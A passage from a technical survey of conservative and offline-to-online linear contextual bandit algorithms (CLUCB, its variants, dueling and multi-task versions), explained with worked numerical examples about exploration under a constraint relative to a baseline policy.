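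Companies face the same problem with their production logs. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte and Aouali, 2025), from the advertising company Criteo, points out that reward models often fail to separate the effect of the action from that of the context. Its method takes each successful record, draws another action that the baseline could have taken in the same context, and trains a model to predict which of the two led to the success. By Bayes' rule, if the two actions have success rates r₁ and r₂, the probability that it was the first is r₁/(r₁ + r₂). A visitor who is twice as likely to play anything doubles both rates and leaves this probability unchanged, so the model mainly has to learn how the actions differ. The method did consistently better than direct reward models in simulations and real deployments. This formula holds only if the alternative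 is drawn with the probabilities the baseline really used, so it fails if those depended on something the company can no longer reconstruct.

### When the company knows only the size of the bias

A company may suspect that its old estimates are biased without knowing the cause. Suppose it estimates from its log that two features have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and it must choose between an item with only the first feature and an item with only the second. It believes that these estimates are within a distance of 0.2 of the true weights. If both true weights are 0.14 higher than estimated, the first item is still better. But if the first is 0.14 lower and the second is 0.14 higher, which is an error of the same size, the second item is better, with a reward of 0.64 against 0.46.

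Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* that knowing only a limit ρ on the total size of the bias can be nearly useless. Even a learner that knows the biased parameter exactly has a worst-case regret of at least the order of min(ρT, √(dT)). When T is large, this is about the regret of a learner with no old data.

Han and colleagues replace the single limit on bias with a separate one for each direction. Their algorithm calculates two optimistic estimates of each action's reward. One uses only new data, and the other also uses the old data and is raised to allow for the possible bias in that direction. The algorithm takes the lower estimate, so old data can help in directions where they are trustworthy without preventing the learner from correcting their errors elsewhere. The limits have to come from outside knowledge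 or further assumptions. They also offer a version that estimates the limits from old and new data together.

### Features that stay hidden

In *Linear Bandits with Partially Observable Features* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), the learner never sees some of the features, even while it is choosing. Exploration does not necessarily help. Suppose one item has a visible feature of 1 and an expected reward of 0.6, while another has a visible feature of 2 and an expected reward of 0.4. A learner that assumes rewards are proportional to the visible feature will fit a positive weight, whatever mixture of the two items it tries. It will then rank the second item higher and lose 0.2 in expected reward per visit forever.

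Kim and colleagues add artificial features orthogonal to the visible ones. In this example, the visible feature has values (1, 2) for the two items, and an artificial feature with values (2, −1) is orthogonal to it. Weights of 0.28 and 0.16 on the two features give rewards of exactly 0.6 and 0.4. The learner can now find the better item, although 0.28 need not be the true weight of the visible feature. Kim and colleagues prove that average regret per round tends to zero when the artificial features are combined with a doubly robust estimator. *Bilinear Bandits with Partially Observable Features* (2026) extends the approach to choosing pairs, such as a user and an item, when both sides have hidden features.

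Records may also omit different features for different items. Dasarathy, Gattani and Jain (2026), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions*, consider a learner that sees each feature of each available item independently with probability p. They show that regret in general grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds, because the learner cannot infer the missing values. The learner can do much better if the features are closely related. For example, if every item's second feature is twice its first, seeing either one reveals the other.

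Their algorithm learns how two features are related from the available items that show both, including items it does not choose. Each item shows both with probability p², which is only 4% at p = 0.2, so learning is slow but possible. In the log of Tennenholtz and colleagues, however, the same columns are missing from every record, so a visible feature and a hidden one never appear together.

Dasarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated items with 30 features that varied in only three directions. It did much better than replacing missing values with zero when most values were missing, but little better when 80% were visible. The missing values were chosen at random. If a service instead tended to leave out the running time of its longest items, the relations the algorithm learned from the remaining items could be wrong for the long ones.

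### Forecasts in place of contexts

Sometimes the context is unknown when the decision is made. In the farming model of Lin and colleagues, the farmer uses a forecast, which gives the probabilities of different weather and soil conditions, to choose seed. The learner uses each seed's average feature vector under the forecast. Suppose a seed has features (1, 0) in a dry season and (0, 1) in a wet one. With a 70% chance of a dry season, its average features are (0.7, 0.3). In a linear model, these averages give the exact expected reward, so the unknown weather only adds noise.

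Lin and colleagues describe the loss from not knowing the context as a constant that does not depend on the number of rounds, T. But the bound they use for it is 4√(2T log(1/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, and this grows with T. At δ = 0.05, the bound is about 98 after 100 rounds, which is nearly the largest loss possible because rewards lie between 0 and 1. After 10,000 rounds it is about 980, or 0.1 per round, so the average loss does tend to zero.

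The farmer can learn less from the records if they omit the actual weather. If the forecast is always even, the average features are (0.5, 0.5) every year, and records of forecasts and harvests determine only the average of the dry and wet weights. A farmer who also recorded the actual weather could estimate both weights from the same harvests, and would need both to predict harvests if the climate is becoming drier. The model also assumes that the farmer knows nothing about the coming weather beyond the forecast. If the farmer noticed early signs of drought and planted a hardy seed in those years, that seed would look worse in the records than it is, just as the medication looked worse because it was given to severe cases.

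### Lists that people stop reading

A service that shows a list of items often gets no data on the items near the bottom. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit*, model a user who reads from the top and stops at some point, for example after clicking on an item. The service records the user's response to each item up to that point. If users click on each item they read with probability 0.3 and stop at the first click, the chance that they read the fifth item is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the chance that they read the tenth is 0.7⁹, or 4%.

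The baseline's ordering therefore determines how much the service learns about each item. An item always in tenth place has about one twenty-fifth as many useful records as the one at the top. Wang and colleagues account for this in their analysis with p*, the smallest probability that a user reads a whole list. Their main algorithm, like the first algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, does not update its estimate after showing the baseline's list, even for items the user has read.

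Their model assumes that an item's appeal does not depend on what else the user has rejected. If users differ in a way that the log omits, position can bias the estimates as well as reduce the number of records. Suppose half the users never click on anything, while the other half click on each item they read with probability 0.6. An item in first place gets a click from 30% of those who read it. By fifth place, nearly all the users still reading never click, so the same item gets a click from only 1.5% of them. Even unlimited records from a fixed ordering would still give the 1.5% figure, whereas showing the item first to a random sample of users would quickly reveal the 30%.

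## Trying new actions while limiting losses against the baseline

To learn about an unexplored direction, a company has to take an action whose features have a component in that direction. The information from each trial grows with the square of that component. In the two-feature example, the baseline's item has features (1, 1), so the log doesn't determine the difference between the two weights, which corresponds to the direction (1, −1). An item with features (1.1, 1.1) has no component in this direction, so playing it reveals nothing about the difference. The close match (1.5, 0) has a component of 1.06, while a slight variation on the baseline's item, such as (1.1, 0.9), has a component of 0.14. One play of the close match therefore gives as much information about the difference as about 56 plays of the variation.

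The close match is also riskier. With rewards between 0 and 1, it could earn as little as 0.2, while the variation must earn between 0.75 and 0.85.

### Choosing what to try

One rule is to take the action whose features the data cover worst, as Zhu and colleagues suggest for comparisons. This rule suits a fixed-length test meant only to estimate θ*. It doesn't use rewards, so it keeps choosing an item even after the data show it is bad.

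*Optimism* means taking the action with the highest reward that the confidence set allows, which rules out any action that cannot be the best. For example, playing an item with features (0.5, 0) would also reveal the difference between the weights, but an optimistic company never plays it because it can earn at most 0.33. This usually saves money, although playing a poor item is sometimes the quickest way to find out which of two good ones is better.

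### The CLUCB algorithm

Neither rule limits what the company can lose while it learns. Kazerouni and colleagues add such a limit. At every round t, the company's total expected reward so far must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned:

Σ (expected reward of the company's actions) ≥ (1 − α) Σ (expected reward of the baseline's actions)

With α = 0.1, the company may be at most 10% behind the baseline at any time. Their first algorithm, CLUCB (conservative linear UCB, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound), assumes that the company knows the baseline's expected rewards. Each round has four steps:

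1. Construct a confidence set for θ*. At the start, this is every θ up to an assumed length B. Later it is an ellipsoid around the ridge estimate, which contains θ* at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Find the optimistic action.
3. Find the lowest total reward that any single θ in the set gives to this action and all earlier optimistic actions together. Add the known rewards from earlier baseline rounds, and check whether the sum meets the constraint.
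4. If it does, take the optimistic action and update the confidence set. Otherwise, take the baseline's action and leave the set unchanged.

As long as the confidence set contains θ*, the company never breaks the constraint.

### Paying for the first trial

The two-feature example shows how the check works without noise. The known baseline reward gives the equation θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.8, and with rewards between 0 and 1, each untried item could earn anything from 0.2 to 1. Suppose the company may lose at most 10% of the baseline's reward. After n baseline rounds, it can try one of these items if

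0.8n + 0.2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.8 × (n + 1)

which requires n to be at least 6.5. Seven baseline rounds therefore pay for a first trial in round 8. If the company tries the close match, it earns 0.9 and learns that θ₁ = 0.6, so θ₂ must be 0.2. If it tries the hit (0, 1.5), it earns 0.3 and learns the same two numbers. Either way, it plays the close match from round 9 onwards. Its total regret is 0.7 if it tried the close match first and 1.3 if it tried the hit, whereas the greedy company loses 0.1 per visit forever. With an allowance of 1% instead of 10%, the first trial would have to wait for 74 baseline rounds.

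CLUCB would take longer, because it leaves the baseline's data and the equation θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.8 out of its confidence set. Given only that θ* has length at most 1, it would have to allow for a reward of −1.5 from the close match, and would need 28 baseline rounds before its first trial. Ruling out negative expected rewards would reduce this to nine, and adding the equation would reduce it to seven. The equation also makes the trial more informative, since playing the close match would otherwise reveal θ₁ but not θ₂.

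When rewards are noisy, one trial is not enough. Each trial that could earn as little as 0.2 uses up the allowance from 6.5 baseline rounds, so showing the close match to twenty visitors would take 130 baseline rounds if the company had to assume a reward of 0.2 each time. In practice, good results raise the lower limit on the item's reward, so later trials use up less of the allowance.

### Why the cost of caution stops growing

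CLUCB's regret from optimistic rounds is at most that of an ordinary optimistic algorithm, which grows like d√T over T rounds with d features, ignoring logarithms. Each baseline round adds the difference between the best action's reward and the baseline's. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the number of baseline rounds stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the algorithm runs.

Suppose the algorithm has already taken n baseline actions and m − 1 optimistic ones, and the next optimistic action fails the check. Let r be the lowest expected reward that the baseline ever earns, and Δ the smallest gap between the best action and the baseline's. Ignoring logarithms, a failed check implies

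α r n < c d √m − (Δ + α r) m

where c depends on the noise and on B. The left side is the allowance saved up in baseline rounds. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty about what the optimistic actions have earned, and the second is what they add to the allowance by improving on the baseline. The uncertainty grows only like √m, so the right side rises to a maximum of (cd)²/(4(Δ + αr)), then falls and eventually becomes negative. The number of earlier baseline rounds therefore satisfies

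n < (cd)² / (4αr(Δ + αr))

This limit does not depend on T. If the baseline is nearly the best policy, so that Δ is close to 0, halving α multiplies the limit by four.

A fixed limit can still be very large. Take the two-feature example with play-or-no-play rewards, α = 0.1, λ = 1, B = 1 and a failure probability of 0.001. The constants in the proof then allow about 8 million baseline rounds. (The published theorem has a misprint in this constant, as Garcelon and colleagues point out, so this figure follows the proof.)

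The simulation with 100 actions, averaged over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each, was more encouraging. The baseline, the tenth best action, explores only one of the four dimensions, so information about the other three had to come from the optimistic rounds. CLUCB followed the baseline at first, and its regret per round stayed constant. Once it started exploring, which happened sooner when α was larger, its regret per round approached that of the ordinary optimistic algorithm. In the first 1,000 rounds, the ordinary algorithm broke the constraint many times, especially for small α, but CLUCB never did.

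### When the baseline's rewards are unknown

The second algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, CLUCB2, has to learn the baseline's rewards, so it updates its confidence set after every round.

The check also changes. In a baseline round, the company earns exactly what the baseline would have earned, so the two rewards cancel except for the share α that the company is allowed to lose. CLUCB2 takes the optimistic action if

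(lowest total for the optimistic actions) + α × (lowest total for past baseline rounds) ≥ (1 − α) × (highest total the baseline could have earned in the optimistic rounds)

where the first and last totals include the current round. The company must supply a lower limit r on the baseline's reward, which the algorithm uses whenever the confidence set gives a lower figure for past baseline rounds.

Regret grows at the same rate as for CLUCB, but the fixed part of the bound is now proportional to 1/(αr)², so a large gap Δ no longer reduces the number of baseline rounds the bound allows. The check is also stricter than necessary because it can use one θ for the lowest totals and another for the highest, although only one θ can be true. Minimizing the difference between the two sides, with the same θ in both, would be equally safe.

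### A less cautious check

Garcelon and colleagues found that CLUCB follows the baseline for much longer than the constraint requires, and changed it in two ways. Their algorithm, also called CLUCB2, is different from the one just described.

The first change concerns past rewards. CLUCB calculates the lowest total that its earlier optimistic actions could have earned. Garcelon and colleagues instead add up the observed rewards and subtract a margin for chance. After m optimistic rounds, this margin is of order √m, while the uncertainty in CLUCB's calculation is of order √(dm), where d is the number of features. With 100 features, the latter is ten times as large. Their algorithm needs the linear model only for the lower limit on the next action's reward.

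The second change gives the algorithm more actions to choose from. CLUCB considers one new action and returns to the baseline if that action fails the check. Garcelon and colleagues check every action and take the most optimistic one that passes. In the two-feature example, a company that uses the baseline equation could play the variation (1.1, 0.9) from the first round, because it earns at least 0.747 and the constraint requires only 0.72. Its true reward is 0.84, so playing it would add more to the allowance than a baseline round would. It would also reveal a little about the weights.

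In each simulated setting, they generated 70 problems and reported the one in which their changes helped least. With ten actions and no features, the margin for luck alone reduced regret by 43%, the wider choice alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. With 30 actions and 100 features, regret fell by 38%, almost entirely because of the wider choice. On a data set of joke ratings, their algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB. They could not prove that regret grows at a slower rate.

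Garcelon and colleagues also consider a manager who checks the total only at fixed intervals. The company can then use the allowance before earning it. If the first check comes after round 8, the company can play the close match in round 1 and the baseline's item in the next seven rounds. If the manager might check at any time, the company has to meet the constraint in every round.

### Exploring with comparisons

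A company that learns from comparisons can't reuse CLUCB's check unchanged, because the check needs a lower limit on total reward and comparisons do not identify the overall level of reward. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) constructs a problem in which every possible pair of options meets the constraint, yet an algorithm with CLUCB's check returns to the baseline in at least a fraction (1 − α)/2 of the rounds (45% when α = 0.1), and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens even if the algorithm is given the baseline's exact rewards, because it does not use them to narrow its confidence set.

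One solution scores each option by the probability that a person would prefer it to the best one available. This probability depends only on the difference in reward, so the best option, compared with itself, always scores 0.5. The constraint requires the better option's scores, summed across pairs, to stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's total score.

For linear rewards, their algorithm first discards options that the data show to be worse than another. Among the rest, it proposes the pair whose feature difference the data cover worst. If this pair fails the check, the algorithm instead shows the baseline's option with the remaining option whose difference from it is most uncertain. That difference is at least half as uncertain as the proposed pair's, so the company keeps learning while being cautious, whereas comparing the baseline with itself would only give a coin toss.

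Deb and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated problems with ten features, 50 options and α = 0.05. A version without the constraint fell to 84% of the baseline's total score and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 of 10,000 rounds. The constrained algorithm never fell below 99%, but it had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained version. Always choosing the baseline led to 3.5 times the constrained algorithm's regret. These results used a confidence set one twentieth as wide as the theory prescribes, so the proof of safety does not cover them. The constraint also does not account for the worse option in each pair, which could be a very bad answer that a user still has to read.

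### Using the log to explore less

A company with a large log needs to explore only the actions whose rewards it can't estimate well from the log. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) study this in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, using a model in which each action has its own weights. The company first identifies the actions whose weights the log determines to within a small error ε. It then runs an optimistic algorithm that treats these estimates as final, and it collects new rewards only when it takes one of the other actions.

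One simulation had 20 actions, 12 of them with accurate estimates, and in each context the old policy never took 20% of the actions. A refined version of the method, which also reuses good choices from the log, needed about a fifth as many new rewards as learning from scratch. However, the researchers produced the accurate estimates by adding small random errors to the true weights, not from a log. On three classification data sets, where the method had to estimate the weights itself, the simpler version did about as well as learning from scratch because it had too few records.

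If the company treats its estimates as final, it also never finds out when an error of ε has made it prefer the wrong action. The regret bound therefore includes a term proportional to ε times the number of rounds in which the company relies on the log. The risk is greater if conditions have changed since the log was made. The algorithm of Han and colleagues avoids this by keeping a separate estimate based only on new data.

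When actions share weights, the relevant quantity is the number of unexplored directions. The algorithm in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, by Chandak and colleagues, switches between optimism and pessimism and has regret guarantees close to those of both. Its offline guarantee depends on the total number of old records, so a million copies of one record count as much as a million varied ones. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

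*Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) considers a log that covers all but k of the d directions well. It proves that regret then grows like k√T, ignoring logarithms, and that no algorithm can do better when the available actions fill a ball. Earlier analyses gave √(dkT), which is five times as large for d = 100 and k = 4. They allowed for errors in all d weights at once, although errors in well-covered directions are too small to affect predictions much.

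A direction is "well covered" only if the squared features along it add up to at least (d − k)T/k. In the same example with 10,000 new rounds, this is 240,000 for each of 96 directions, which requires at least 23 million old records if no feature vector is longer than 1. The algorithm that switches between optimism and pessimism limits regret relative to an offline baseline, but none of these methods guarantees that total reward will stay above a fixed fraction of the baseline's at every round. A company that needs such a guarantee would have to add a check like CLUCB's.

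### If the model or its limits are wrong

CLUCB's guarantee requires rewards to be linear in the features. Suppose two items have a single feature, with values 1 and 2, and earn 0.2 and 1.0. No single weight fits both. If the company plays them equally often, least squares gives a weight of 0.44 and predicts a total of 1.32 for each pair of plays, 10% above the true total of 1.2. The accumulated overstatement grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the margin for uncertainty grows only with the square root of that number, so the check will eventually pass when it should fail.

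The version by Garcelon and colleagues is more robust to a wrong model because it counts the rewards the company has received and uses the model only for the next action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a wrong model can increase the shortfall by at most 1.

Both algorithms also need correct limits on the noise and on the length of θ*. In the two-feature example, θ* has length 0.63. If a company assumed a maximum of 0.5, CLUCB's initial confidence set would exclude θ*, and the company could not rely on the guarantee.

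### A limit on every round

The constraint limits the total loss but not the loss in any one round. After 1,000 baseline rounds with a reward of 0.8 each, a company with a 10% allowance could show 111 visitors in a row an item that none of them plays and still meet the constraint. A streaming service might accept this, but in medicine, good results for the previous thousand patients do not compensate the next one for a bad treatment. The losses could also fall mainly on one group of patients.

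A *stage-wise* constraint requires every action to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's. In the two-feature example, the minimum is 0.72. If the close match and the hit are the only alternatives, the company can never try either, because each could earn as little as 0.2.

The company can still learn under the stage-wise constraint if some items have features close to those of the baseline item. An item with features (1 + ε, 1 − ε) earns at least 0.8 − 0.533ε, so the company can safely go as far as (1.15, 0.85). One play of this item provides 1/25 as much information as one play of the close match. The cumulative constraint allows one play of the close match for every 6.5 baseline rounds. Getting the same amount of information therefore takes 25 rounds under the stage-wise constraint and 7.5 under the cumulative one.

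*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) applies a stage-wise constraint to many related tasks at once. Each task has its own list of d weights, but all the lists lie in a shared r-dimensional subspace. With d = 100 features and r = 2, pooling data across tasks can reveal the subspace, leaving only two numbers to estimate for each task.

Their algorithm, Safe-AltGDmin, begins by mixing the baseline's feature vector φ with a random vector ζ:

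(1 − ρ)φ + ρζ

A small ρ keeps the mixture safe. If the baseline earns 0.8, the random vector's expected reward is never below −1 and α is 0.1, then ρ can be at most 0.044. The information from the random part grows with ρ², so about 500 rounds of this mixture provide as much of that information as one round of ζ alone. The company must also be able to find or create an action with the mixed features. The random phase lasts 100 rounds in a run of 10,000. The algorithm then estimates the weights and acts greedily, updating its estimates at increasingly long intervals.

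In simulations with 100 tasks, 100 features and r = 2, the baseline took the fifth best of ten actions. Neither Safe-AltGDmin nor a safe form of Thompson sampling that treated each task separately ever broke the constraint, and Safe-AltGDmin had the lower regret of the two. Two multi-task methods that did not enforce the constraint had even lower regret but broke it many times.

The theory does not show that the method can provide data in directions the baseline leaves unexplored. The proofs assume that the baseline's features vary equally in every direction, so the estimation guarantee holds even with ρ = 0. They also treat the features of the greedy actions as independent random draws with mean zero, which would make the average expected reward of those actions zero. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive after the first phase and plan to relax it.

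If each task's weights keep a fixed size, their regret bound grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. The bound has an explicit factor of the square root of the number of tasks, and it also contains the largest singular value of the weight matrix. They treat this value as a constant, but under that condition it also grows at least with the square root of the number of tasks.

The experiments were also easier than most real problems. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001. In a further test on MovieLens film ratings, the algorithm again never broke the constraint, but all five tasks had the same true weights.
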